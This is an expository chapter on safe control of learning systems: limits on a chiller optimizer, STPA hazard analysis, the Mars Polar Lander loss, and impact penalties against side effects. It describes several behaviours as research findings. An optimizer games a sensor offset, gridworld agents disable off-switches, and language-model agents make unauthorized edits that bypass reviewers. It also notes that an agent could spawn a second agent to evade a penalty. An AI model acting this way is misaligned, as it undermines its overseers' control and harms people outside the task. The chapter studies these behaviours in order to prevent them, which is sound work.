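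The managers accepted small violations of the limits on readings, which seems to call for a penalty instead of a hard limit. But the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalty values from them. A manager would have had to say how many kilowatts it is worth using to keep the water from being one degree too warm for an hour, and few people have had reason to form a view on that. So the team kept the hard limits, relied on the predictions to satisfy them, and adjusted the limits by hand.

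The team kept the chillers' switching order out of the agent's control so that the chillers would wear evenly, but this left part of the plant out of the optimization.

A rule could also fail because some sensors reported in different units from the limits. A maximum of 45 meant as Fahrenheit does nothing if the sensor reports Celsius, because chilled water never gets near 45 °C. A limit also applies to the sensor's reading, which may differ from the water's actual temperature. One limit kept the temperature in the common pipe at or below 45 °F, and the chillers' own sensors read 2 °F higher than the sensor in that pipe. The agent learned to set the chillers to 47 °F, which brought the pipe's reading to exactly 45 °F and saved energy. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe's sensor was accurate. But if that sensor was reading 2 °F low, the water was too warm.

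The problem has persisted in later field trials, as when the occupants of the Indiana house complained of cold. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, still describes the evidence from real deployments as narrower, and lists the need for accurate simulators as one limit on the method's success. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants. One would have spared them much slow learning on live equipment, but it would not have shown which of the simulated situations a manager would object to.

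### Hazard analysis

The team found the gaps in its list during the trials. Hazard analysis is a way to look for such gaps before anyone switches a system on, by working through the ways it could do harm. The older methods mostly look for failures. A fault tree starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it, while failure modes and effects analysis starts from each part and examines how it could break. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which every part works as designed.

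Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe a rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Parked cars on Washington state's ferries move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars, and the ferries were stuck until enough tow trucks arrived. A search for broken parts would not have found the cause, because no part had broken.

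The command to turn off a chiller can illustrate the four steps of STPA. Suppose a plant serves offices, a laboratory and a clinic with two chillers that can each supply 500 tons of cooling (a ton is about 3.5 kW).

The analysts begin with losses, meaning anything the people with a stake in the plant would find unacceptable, which here might include harm to patients, ruined laboratory work and a damaged chiller. They then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. One hazard is that the plant supplies less cooling than the building needs, and another is that a chiller runs in conditions that damage it. A broken pump is not a hazard because it is only one possible cause, and listing causes tends to narrow the search too early. Hazards can also include states that lose money. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* includes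 a chemical reactor exercise that lists being unable to make the product as a hazard, alongside the release of a toxic chemical.

Stating the opposite of a hazard gives a constraint, such as "the plant must supply as much cooling as the building needs". Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when prevention fails. For this plant, one such constraint might be that if cooling runs short, the plant must detect the shortage and supply the clinic and the laboratory first.

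Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what commands what. The operator is at the top, above the optimizer, the building's control system and the chillers' own controllers, with commands going down and readings coming back up. For each controller, the analysts write out its responsibilities, the information it needs to carry them out, and which reading would supply that information. The optimizer is responsible for running enough chillers, so it needs information about the load for the next couple of hours and whether the other chiller is available. The plant measures the load, but perhaps no reading shows that a technician is going to take the other chiller apart after lunch, and the diagram makes that gap visible.

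The third step is to identify how each command could be unsafe. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* lists four ways, and each suggests a rule for the chiller.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Water flow through a chiller drops too low and it keeps running | Turn the chiller off when flow falls below its minimum |
| Given when it causes harm | The other chiller cannot carry the load alone | Turn it off only if the other can carry the load for two hours |
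| Too early or too late | The chiller stops before its replacement is delivering cold water | Wait until the replacement reaches its setpoint |
| Too short or too long | The chiller restarts within minutes, or stays off as the load climbs | Set a minimum time off, and a load at which it must restart |

The two hours in the table come from the real plants' limit on how often a chiller may switch on and off. Suppose the load is 450 tons now and will be 550 tons in an hour. One chiller can meet the current load, so a controller that looks only 15 minutes ahead could turn off the other without predicting a shortfall. An hour later, the building would be 50 tons short, and the other chiller would have to stay off for another hour.

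The last step is to ask why a controller would give the unsafe command, or why a safe command might not work. The optimizer might turn off the wrong chiller because a load sensor reads low, or because an operator has just switched off the other one by hand. The building's control system might also block a correct command to start the replacement, and the optimizer might carry on as if the replacement were running. Each cause leads to a further requirement, such as a signal that confirms the replacement is running.

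Luo and colleagues got the two-hour rule from cooling experts and plant data, without any such analysis. Deriving it on paper is weak evidence that the method works, because the rule was already known. The method is useful for the rows that cover cases nobody had thought about.

### Does it find more?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with fault trees, failure modes analysis and two other established methods, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the others found and many more, often ones that involved software and no failure. They report that in some comparisons there had been a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They add that STPA took much less time and money.

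STPA may have an advantage for a reason that Thomas (2024) points out in *STPA Introduction*. Listing a system's functions and asking how each could fail does not help anyone notice a missing function, or one that is unsafe as designed, as a function of the ferry cars was. But the claims of an advantage come from the people who developed and teach STPA, and the handbook refers readers to presentations at their own workshops for details. A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, since somebody has to check every entry. The tests with a hidden accident are much stronger evidence, because the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion of STPA. Repeating them with independent, similarly trained teams and a larger set of accidents would come close to settling the question.

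### The Mars Polar Lander

Leveson's case for methods like this rests on her claim, in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM, that virtually all software accidents stem from unsafe requirements, meaning that the software met its specification but the specification was wrong. In hundreds of accidents over 40 years, she had not seen one in which programmers had wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. If she is right, testing helps less than people expect, because it compares the software with its requirements and cannot show that the requirements are wrong.

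One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999 as it descended to the planet. *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, the report of a review board at JPL, the NASA laboratory responsible for the mission, reconstructs the likely cause. Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The software had to stop the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

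The lander's legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the jolt could make a sensor signal a touchdown for a few hundredths of a second. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two positive readings in a row, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count. The signal soon ended, but the record stayed in memory. At 40 metres the software checked whether any sensor was stuck on, found none, and marked them all as healthy. Because it now had a healthy sensor and a recorded touchdown, it shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen from there and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour.

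Engineers had foreseen this danger. Under a system requirement, the software could not use the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure they later changed to 40. The rule was meant to guard against false signals, but nobody wrote that down. When the requirements were carried over into the software specification, that sentence was left out, while the ones around it were kept. The programmers did not know the reason for the rule, and no test checked it. One extra line in the next lander's software fixed the fault by clearing the old record.

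Leveson and Thomas suggest that the software engineers chose to start reading the sensors early to even out the load on the processor. JPL's account is more favorable to the engineers, since the early start was itself a written requirement, based on trouble with uneven processor load in earlier missions. The two rules were sensible and came from different experiences, but they were safe together only with the missing sentence.

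People on the project also knew enough to have found the fault. A test of the legs on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signals. Two weeks later, programmers and reviewers went through the code line by line without the engineer responsible for the sensors. In June 1998 a test of the legs with the flight software running might have caught the fault, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. Technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the leg test. Engineers found the fault only after the loss, when one who was testing the next lander pressed the touchdown button too early, let go, and was surprised to see the engines shut down.

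This explanation is very likely but unproven. The lander sent no data during its descent, and SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board could not rule out other causes. In each of two later tests on the sister lander, however, at least one leg gave a false signal that lasted long enough to stop the engines.

### Whose fault is a missing rule?

Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software*, doubt that requirements deserve so much of the blame. After an accident, they argue, it is easy to reason that engineers would have fixed the problem if they had known about it, so the requirements must have been at fault, but this reasoning applies to almost any flaw. They also show that the share of failures attributed to requirements depends heavily on who classifies them. The UK's Health and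 Safety Executive attributed 40% of the control system incidents it reviewed to requirements, 26% to hardware and 11% to software bugs. A study of more than 1,000 bug reports attributed 24% to requirements, and an earlier one of more than 16,000 attributed 8%.

Their own example is a Boeing 717 that lost power in one engine after takeoff from Launceston, Australia, in October 2002. The engine's controller had two channels so that one could take over from the other, but both had shut down. One had a memory error that the programmers had not allowed for, which fits the idea of a flawed requirement. The other had cracked solder joints. Both channels used the same type of resistor pack, so heating and cooling could crack the joints in either one, and a new software requirement would not have prevented that. Within a month, two more engines had lost power in the same way.

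The Mars Polar Lander supports both sides. A requirement was missing, as Leveson says, but somebody had written it and somebody else had lost it, and repeating the leg test could have caught the mistake. The remedy is much the same whether this was a failure of requirements, communication or testing. In a paper on spacecraft accidents, Leveson complained that several investigations blamed the software without examining how it was developed, so it may be impossible to tell from the existing reports what share of failures were due to requirements. Her "virtually all" is too strong a claim to rest on one expert's case files, but requirements were still the largest category in the British review, at 40%.

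The case also shows why a written rule needs its reason beside it. STPA requires every constraint to refer to the hazard it prevents, and every hazard to a loss. The rule "ignore the sensors above 40 metres, because the legs give false signals when they unfold" would have been much harder to drop by accident. If a cooling plant's manager says only that the water must stay below 45 °F, nobody can tell later whether the limit protects a clinic or a machine that the owners sold ten years ago.

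STPA might not have saved the lander. Analysts using it ask what could make the software record a landing that had not happened, and a false sensor signal is an obvious answer. But someone would have had to know that unfolding the legs produced such a signal, and the person most likely to know had missed the review. Johnson and Holloway warn against claiming that a favourite technique would have prevented an accident, since nobody can rerun the project to check.

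### What neither approach finds

Working with the managers during a trial reveals only the rules for situations that arise while somebody is watching. A three-month trial may include no chiller breakdown or week of extreme heat, when the rules matter most. STPA can cover events that have never happened, but it starts from the losses that people name. If nobody invites the laboratory upstairs to the meeting, its ruined samples will be missing from the list and from every later step.

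Its diagram also shows commands and readings, and usually leaves out which parts are physically close to each other. Leveson and Thomas give the spread of fire as an example. In a plant room, a pump leaking above an electrical cabinet would be easy to miss on such a diagram, though a person with a torch would quickly spot it.

STPA also doesn't supply the numbers for limits. In the handbook's aircraft example, the brakes must slow the aircraft within "TBD seconds" of landing, where TBD means "to be determined". An analysis can establish that a chiller needs a minimum time off, but an engineer needs calculations or experience with the machine to decide whether that should be ten minutes or two hours. A trial is better for finding these numbers because it shows when a limit is too tight to work with. Neither approach determines how heavily the controller should weigh a small violation. STPA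 lets people rank their losses, but a ranking doesn't specify how many kilowatts to give up for one degree.

The handbook says that STPA can identify "unknown unknowns", dangers that engineers used to discover only once a system was in use. Leveson writes in her column that simulation can show only that engineers have handled the things they thought of. STPA has much the same limit. Its steps help people consider combinations they would otherwise skip, but a person still has to come up with each scenario.

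Both kinds of list also go out of date. A new tenant moves in with a room full of servers, or a sensor drifts, and rules that were complete in spring have a gap by autumn. The old controller avoided some of these gaps because its behavior was fixed, but an optimizer that keeps learning can exploit a new gap as soon as doing so saves electricity.

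## Impact penalties: making side effects cost reward

A list of limits protects only the things on it. Impact penalties are meant to protect the rest by reducing the controller's reward when it changes the world, whether or not anyone has named that change as bad. The controller therefore scores best by doing its task with as little disturbance as possible.

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues describe a robot that has to move a box across a room. If a vase stands on the shortest path and the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract points for breaking the vase, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such mishap. Amodei and colleagues link this to the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that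 reasons about actions has to know what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes, and the list of unchanged things is endless. Similarly, the objective "move the box" does not include leaving everything else as it was.

Proponents of impact penalties expect most side effects to be harmful, since people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves and a random change is more likely to spoil that arrangement than improve it. This reasoning is weaker for a badly run plant.

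Software agents still often cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 11 frontier models, tested on 201 office tasks, made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs. Of the runs that reached the requested goal, 12.8% included unauthorized changes, which a check on the goal alone would have missed.

### Reward minus change

An impact penalty subtracts a price for disturbance from the ordinary reward:

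score = reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world, b is the baseline state, d measures how far s is from b, and λ is a weight. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) treats b, d and λ as separate design decisions, each of which can go wrong in its own ways.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use two examples to explain why they prefer penalizing irreversible changes to banning them. One agent can reach its destination slightly sooner by walking through a vase. Another has to break eggs to make an omelette. A ban would save the vase but rule out the omelette. Suppose instead that breaking the vase or the eggs carries a penalty of 5, while the shortcut adds 1 to the reward and the omelette adds 50. The first agent then walks around the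 vase, and the second breaks the eggs.

The measure d is hard to choose because any usable one needs some notion of which changes matter. Amodei and colleagues point out that a spinning fan may count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the software describes it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells a thought experiment about a measure based on mass displaced. An AI's actions tilt the Earth's balance slightly, which shifts the orbits of the planets over a billion years, and killing every human adds very little to the measure by comparison.

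### The older penalty on a controller's own moves

Predictive controllers have long had a similar-looking penalty in their cost function, the term s(Δu)², which applies to each change in the input. It limits how abruptly the controller moves but doesn't depend on the effects of those moves. Raising the chilled water from 7 to 8 °C incurs the same penalty when the building is empty as on an afternoon when the change overheats a laboratory. A controller that raises the water to 12 °C and leaves it there for a month is penalized only for the initial change, however damp the rooms get.

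Some robotics rewards include similar penalties. The reward in *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) includes a penalty on jerky motion, computed from three successive actions. But an arm can push a vase off a table smoothly, so an impact penalty has to measure what happens outside the controller. *MoDem-V2* (2023) reports simulated tests that penalized a robot for using high torque, with weights spanning three orders of magnitude. The robot broke its safety limits about as often as before, and it failed to learn the hardest of the four tasks at all.

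### Measuring lost options

Krakovna and colleagues measure how many possible states of the world an action puts out of reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γᴺ

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is at most 1. If γ is 1, this is simply the best chance of ever getting there. Relative reachability is then

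d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where the sum runs over all states y and |S| is their number. It is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states if we ignore everything else. With all three vases intact, the agent can reach every state. After it breaks one vase it can reach only four, so the relative reachability penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. After two it can reach two states, and after three only one, so the penalty rises to 0.75 and then 0.875. A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first vase and nothing more for the others. Relative reachability does better, but the added penalty halves with each vase. In a room with ten, breaking the tenth would add about a thousandth of the total penalty, so an agent that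 has already broken nine has little reason to spare the last.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its real one. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(a) is the total reward the agent could still collect for that goal after taking action a, and Qᵢ(∅) is the total if it does nothing for one step. The agent's score is

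reward − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / ΣQᵢ(∅)

The controller never pursues the auxiliary goals, which serve only to detect change. Suppose there are two, worth 10 and 8 if the controller waits.

| Action | Reward | First goal | Second goal | Total change | Divided by 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 0.333 |
| B | 0.8 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.056 |

Action A scores 1.0 − 0.333λ and action B scores 0.8 − 0.056λ. The controller picks A when λ is below 0.72 and B when it is above. If λ exceeds 14.4, both actions score below zero and the controller waits.

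The auxiliary goals can be random. In the experiments, each one assigned every state an arbitrary number between 0 and 1, and as few as five were enough in one test. Turner and colleagues attribute this to overlap between goals. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment. The goal people have in mind is probably among those affected, even if nobody has written it down.

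The formula penalizes gains as well as losses, so an action that raised the second goal from 8 to 14 would incur the same penalty as action A. Turner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to penalize an agent for disabling its off-switch. An agent that people are about to shut down can achieve nothing more, so disabling the switch improves its prospects for almost every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not count those gains.

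### Compared with what?

The most obvious baseline for an impact penalty is the world as it was when the agent started. Amodei and colleagues warned that an agent with this baseline would resist every change, including changes that people make. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. In their small test for it, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry person, and the agent has to walk to a goal square. If the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored and the agent loses reward, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt.

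The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never acted. That world includes the changes other people make, so the agent isn't penalized for them. But the agent may undo its own good work, which is called offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt. A cooling controller with this baseline might cool an overheated server room and then let it overheat again.

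Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is penalized once for saving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by breaking it later. But harm is often delayed, and this baseline can miss it. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the breakage is not penalized.

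An impact penalty can catch delayed effects by comparing forecasts of two futures, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. In an off-switch test with γ at 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250 under a goal that rewards being on. That value remains 250 if the agent disables the switch, and falls to 249 if it does nothing for one step, because it could still disable the switch on the next. Without forecasts, the penalty is therefore based on a change of 1. With forecasts, the agent that did nothing has been shut off, so the change is far larger.

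Turner and colleagues forecast nine steps ahead. For a cooling agent that acts every five minutes, like the one Luo and colleagues built, that would be 45 minutes, which is long enough to predict that a room will get too warm but not that a bearing will wear out.

### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested variants of their penalty in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time for at most 20 steps. The agent could earn 1 for its task, and it lost 2 from a hidden score if it caused a particular side effect.

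| Agent | Crate stuck in a corner | Person bumped | Off-switch disabled | Vase saved, then broken | Person's pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Full method without forecasts | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
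| Inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Penalty on losses only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

An agent with no penalty has no reason to block the pallet or break the vase, so it passes both tests. A penalty with a badly chosen baseline gives an agent such a reason. In these tests, relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only losses, and Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five with their design choices. The baseline seems to matter more than whether the penalty counts states or goals.

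Krakovna and colleagues reached a compatible result in a similar comparison. In the sushi test, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1, while one with a relative reachability penalty and the starting-state baseline scored 0. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both relative reachability and attainable utility avoided all the bad incentives the researchers tested for.

These boards have dozens of states, and each was built to contain one known trap. Krakovna and colleagues tuned λ separately for each penalty and board, choosing whichever of eight values between 0.1 and 300 gave the best hidden score. Someone who had that score in a real plant would not need an impact penalty. The tests are good evidence about which designs fall into which traps, but weak evidence about how well any of them would do where nobody knows the traps.

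### SafeLife

In 2020, the work moved to SafeLife, a much larger simulated world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points by building or removing patterns, but its reward does not account for the fragile green patterns in its way. The agent can disturb a changing pattern just by walking past it. SafeLife has billions of states, too many to give each one its own random score.

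Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, let the agent wander at random and trained a neural network to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. They measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Reward compared with the unpenalized agent |
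|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | Higher |
| Build patterns among randomly appearing cells | 39% | 111% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | About the same |

Surprisingly, a single goal worked even though it was unrelated to green cells. Adding more goals did not help, although it had in the gridworlds, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. The size of the effect also varied between runs. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the penalized agent earned 98% of the reward with just over half the side effects.

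They also tried simply penalizing the distance from the starting state. On two of the three tasks with still patterns, this prevented more damage than their method, and on the third it prevented about as much, but the agent earned less reward. When cells appeared at random, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered about, because the world kept changing whatever it did. This supports using the more elaborate measures, since real plants also change by themselves.

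The researchers tested the agents mostly in their training environments, and the penalty did not prevent damaging mistakes during training. When the researchers raised the penalty weight λ high enough, the agents stopped moving.

### A weight that adjusts itself

In 2026 the method reached language-model agents, along with a way to set λ automatically. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with a panel of weaker models that score each proposed action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between each model's score for the action and its score for a designated safe action, such as doing nothing or deferring to a person. The agent picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times this penalty. After each action, the software updates the weight:

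λ ← λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1 and records whether something bad happened, α is the rate of bad outcomes people will accept, and η is a step size. This update is integral action, like the rule that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier to meet a budget.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps, λ has changed by η × (total loss − αT). There is some level L above which the penalty outweighs any gain and the agent always takes the safe action. Above L the loss is therefore 0 and λ falls, so λ can never climb more than one step η beyond L. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss can be at most

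α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T

This holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an opponent. With α = 5%, L = 1, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the agent may cause up to 11 bad outcomes beyond its allowance. That permits a rate of up to 16% over 100 steps and 6.1% over 1,000 steps. If reports of bad outcomes arrive late, the bound grows by the longest delay divided by T. For example, if tenants complain a day after a room gets damp and the controller acts every five minutes, the delay is 288 steps, which adds 3.3 percentage points over a month.

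Overman and Bayati tested the method in text adventure games that annotate unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five instances of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored its options. In one game, with ten runs of 100 steps, target violation rates of 5%, 10% and 15% produced actual rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% with no penalty. The average reward was 55.5 at the 15% target and 54.0 with no penalty, a difference well within the variation between runs. Always taking the safest option earned 35.0.

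The guarantee solves the problem of choosing λ but requires a reliable report of every bad outcome. In the games, a model detected violations from a fixed list of categories. A concern missing from the list produces no loss, so λ never rises to protect it. The rule also lowers λ whenever things go well, and its basic form sets no minimum. After a long safe stretch, λ could turn negative, and the agent would then gain by deviating from the safe action. In another of their tests, Overman and Bayati kept λ from falling below zero.

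A limit on a long-run rate does not suit rare catastrophes. It could work for mildly stuffy rooms, but a 5% rate of frozen evaporators would be unacceptable.

### Favours between colleagues

A penalty can also make an agent less helpful. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that worked on separate tasks in a shared software project. Each agent owned some files, and changes to anyone else's files were supposed to go through a reviewer. When the reviewer was unavailable, owners often made the change themselves as a favour to the other agent. There was always a safe way to do the favour, but some of these changes broke software belonging to a third team, which was absent and could not object.

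The researchers then penalized favours that harmed the absent team. They also tried giving the agents feedback about broken tests instead of a penalty, either by listing recently edited files or by identifying the exact change that caused the damage. In every task in this comparison, the obvious favour does harm.

| Condition | Tasks with a favour | Favours that did harm | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Harmless favours per 100 tasks |
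|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 77.5% | 43.9% | 34 | 43 |
| Penalty for harm | 70.5% | 24.1% | 17 | 54 |
| Feedback listing edited files | 82.5% | 25.5% | 21 | 61 |
| Feedback naming the cause | 87.0% | 20.7% | 18 | 69 |

The penalty halved the number of harmful favours, but the overall favour rate and the other agent's task completion rate each fell by seven points. Feedback that named the cause reduced harm about as much without reducing help. The comparison used one model and 20 runs per condition. Even with 50 runs, the uncertainty in that model's favour rate spanned about 20 points, so a seven-point drop could be chance. The fall in harm is more convincing because all three interventions produced it.

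This penalty targeted a specific harm that the researchers could test for, so it is closer to a side constraint than to a general penalty on change. It worked partly because the agents had a safe alternative. When the only way to help also does damage, a penalty can only affect whether the agent helps and does the damage or does neither.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Most of the baselines depend on the agent being able to do nothing safely. A cleaning robot can stand still, but a car on a winding road will crash if its controller does nothing, as Krakovna and colleagues note. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats incurs no penalty. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that designing safe baselines for continuous control was an open problem that had to be solved before impact penalties could be used there.

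Amodei and colleagues had suggested comparing the agent with a policy known to be safe, even if it performs poorly. This comparison works better for cooling plants than for most systems, because a plant usually has an older controller with years of records. Luo and colleagues already handed control back to one when their agent had no permitted action. But the new controller would not be penalized for side effects the older one already had. If the older one had been wearing out one chiller for years, the new one could do the same without penalty.

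Offsetting is also sometimes right. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door and gets no reward for closing it. A baseline that rewards closing the door may also reward putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues suggest identifying which states are consequences of the task and letting the agent undo only the others, but they had no method for tasks without a clear end.

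If only the robot moves objects, the starting state is a reasonable baseline for measuring its side effects. In *Towards Disturbance-Free Visual Mobile Manipulation* (2021), a household robot loses reward as objects move away from their original places and regains it as they return. Without discounting, the total penalty depends only on what is out of place at the end. The robot learned to move things aside and put them back.

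### Finding the weight

If λ is too low, the penalty doesn't change the agent's behavior, and raising it too far stops the agent from acting at all. The range between may be small. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the attainable value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The change then equaled the whole denominator, so finishing the task scored 1 − λ, and the agent never finished when λ was above 1. Turner and colleagues used 0.67 by default, and with that weight the agent would have picked the disruptive action A in the two-goal example.

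Lindner and colleagues warn that starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent becomes useful can still be risky, because a single reduction may turn an idle agent into an unsafe one. Penalties can also keep an agent from learning its task. In *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), robots that lost reward for the force of their contacts learned to touch nothing, because they met the penalty long before they discovered the reward for the task. The SafeLife researchers avoided this problem by raising λ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1.

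A more principled answer comes from Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. They suppose that the agent does not yet know its true objective and has a fixed chance p at each step of being told. The best behaviour before then is to maximize the expected reward minus

p/(1 − p) × (value of the baseline state − value of the present state)

where value means what the agent could still achieve, on average, over the objectives it might receive. If the correction will take 10 steps on average, p is 0.1 and the weight is 0.11. If it will take 1,000 steps, the weight is 0.001. Options are worth keeping because somebody will come back to use them, and in a plant where nobody ever revises the objective the theory gives the penalty no weight at all.

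The result supports penalizing losses and rewarding gains, whereas attainable utility preservation penalizes both. Turner and colleagues accept that an agent that seeks more options may resist correction, so penalizing gains still serves a purpose that their derivation leaves out. To use the formula, designers would also have to invent a probability for each objective the agent might receive.

### Large changes that people want

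An impact penalty also discourages improvements. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller loses reward for each kilogram of waste it releases. If one reaction releases 1 kg of poison per tonne of product and another releases 5 kg of oxygen, the controller will choose the poison at any penalty weight λ that lets the plant run. The penalty would discourage the controller from capturing carbon dioxide, even if it found a free way to do so.

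This objection is strong against penalties on the amount of change but weaker against penalties on lost options. Luo and colleagues' agent saved energy by running the plant differently from the old controller, so a penalty on every difference would have reduced the agent's reward for those savings. But a different pump speed rarely rules out any later option, so relative reachability would penalize it very little.

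The penalty can also apply only to harm, so that beneficial changes are not penalized. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent maximizes the expected outcome minus β times the rate of harm, where harm is measured against a reference action, such as a treatment less invasive than surgery. However, someone must first define harm, and penalizing change was meant to avoid that.

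Tiny actions can also have large consequences. Lifting a finger eventually alters the weather, so a controller that predicts very well would predict a large deviation after every action and might do nothing. Lindner and colleagues relay a proposal to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, which would average out such chance effects. As far as they knew in 2021, nobody had implemented it.

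### Whose options, and which variables

According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), penalties based on future tasks and attainable utility protect the agent's own options, which may differ from those of the people it affects. In the damp office, a controller that lets the chilled water reach 12 °C on a summer afternoon can bring it back within an hour, so it has lost almost no options, even though the people in the building have lost an afternoon to the damp.

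Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli prove a bound that gives the size of the gap. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and each goal pays between 0 and 1 per step, no goal's value differs between them by more than

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.996 and an hour is divided into five-minute steps, k is 12 and the limit is 11.7 out of a possible 250. The penalty for the damp afternoon is therefore under 5% of the maximum, whatever the auxiliary goals are. The penalty for ruined laboratory samples would be larger, because no later setting can restore them.

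But the model has to include the samples. The auxiliary goals are functions of the state, so if the state is 50 readings from pumps and chillers, no goal can depend on the samples or on humidity. With an impact penalty, people don't have to name each concern, but they still have to include the variables that would reflect it.

Agents may also find ways around the impact measure. Naiff and Goel describe how an agent penalized for gaining power could create a second agent, whose gains do not count. Penalizing decreases in power would close this loophole but bring back the off-switch problem.

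### Simulators and real equipment

Krakovna and colleagues calculated how reachable each state was from every other state, and used a perfect simulator to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. A plant with 50 readings at ten levels each has 10⁵⁰ states, too many for that calculation. Neither the pairwise calculation nor the forecast of inaction is essential, since a learned estimate of one auxiliary goal replaced both in the game SafeLife. But the agent still needed five million steps of practice in the game, which would take more than 47 years on a real plant at one step every five minutes. Engineers could train on past records instead, but if the controller kept most settings constant, those records contain few examples of the changes the penalty is meant to discourage.

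Nobody seems to have published a trial of a general impact penalty on a working plant, aircraft or vehicle. The closest example is a bench experiment in *Multi-Phase Multi-Objective Dexterous Manipulation with Adaptive Hierarchical Curriculum* (2022), where a physical robot arm had to push a cube off a table without touching the other objects. It lost a point if any of them moved. The designers had specified in advance which side effect to avoid, so the penalty didn't need a general measure of change.

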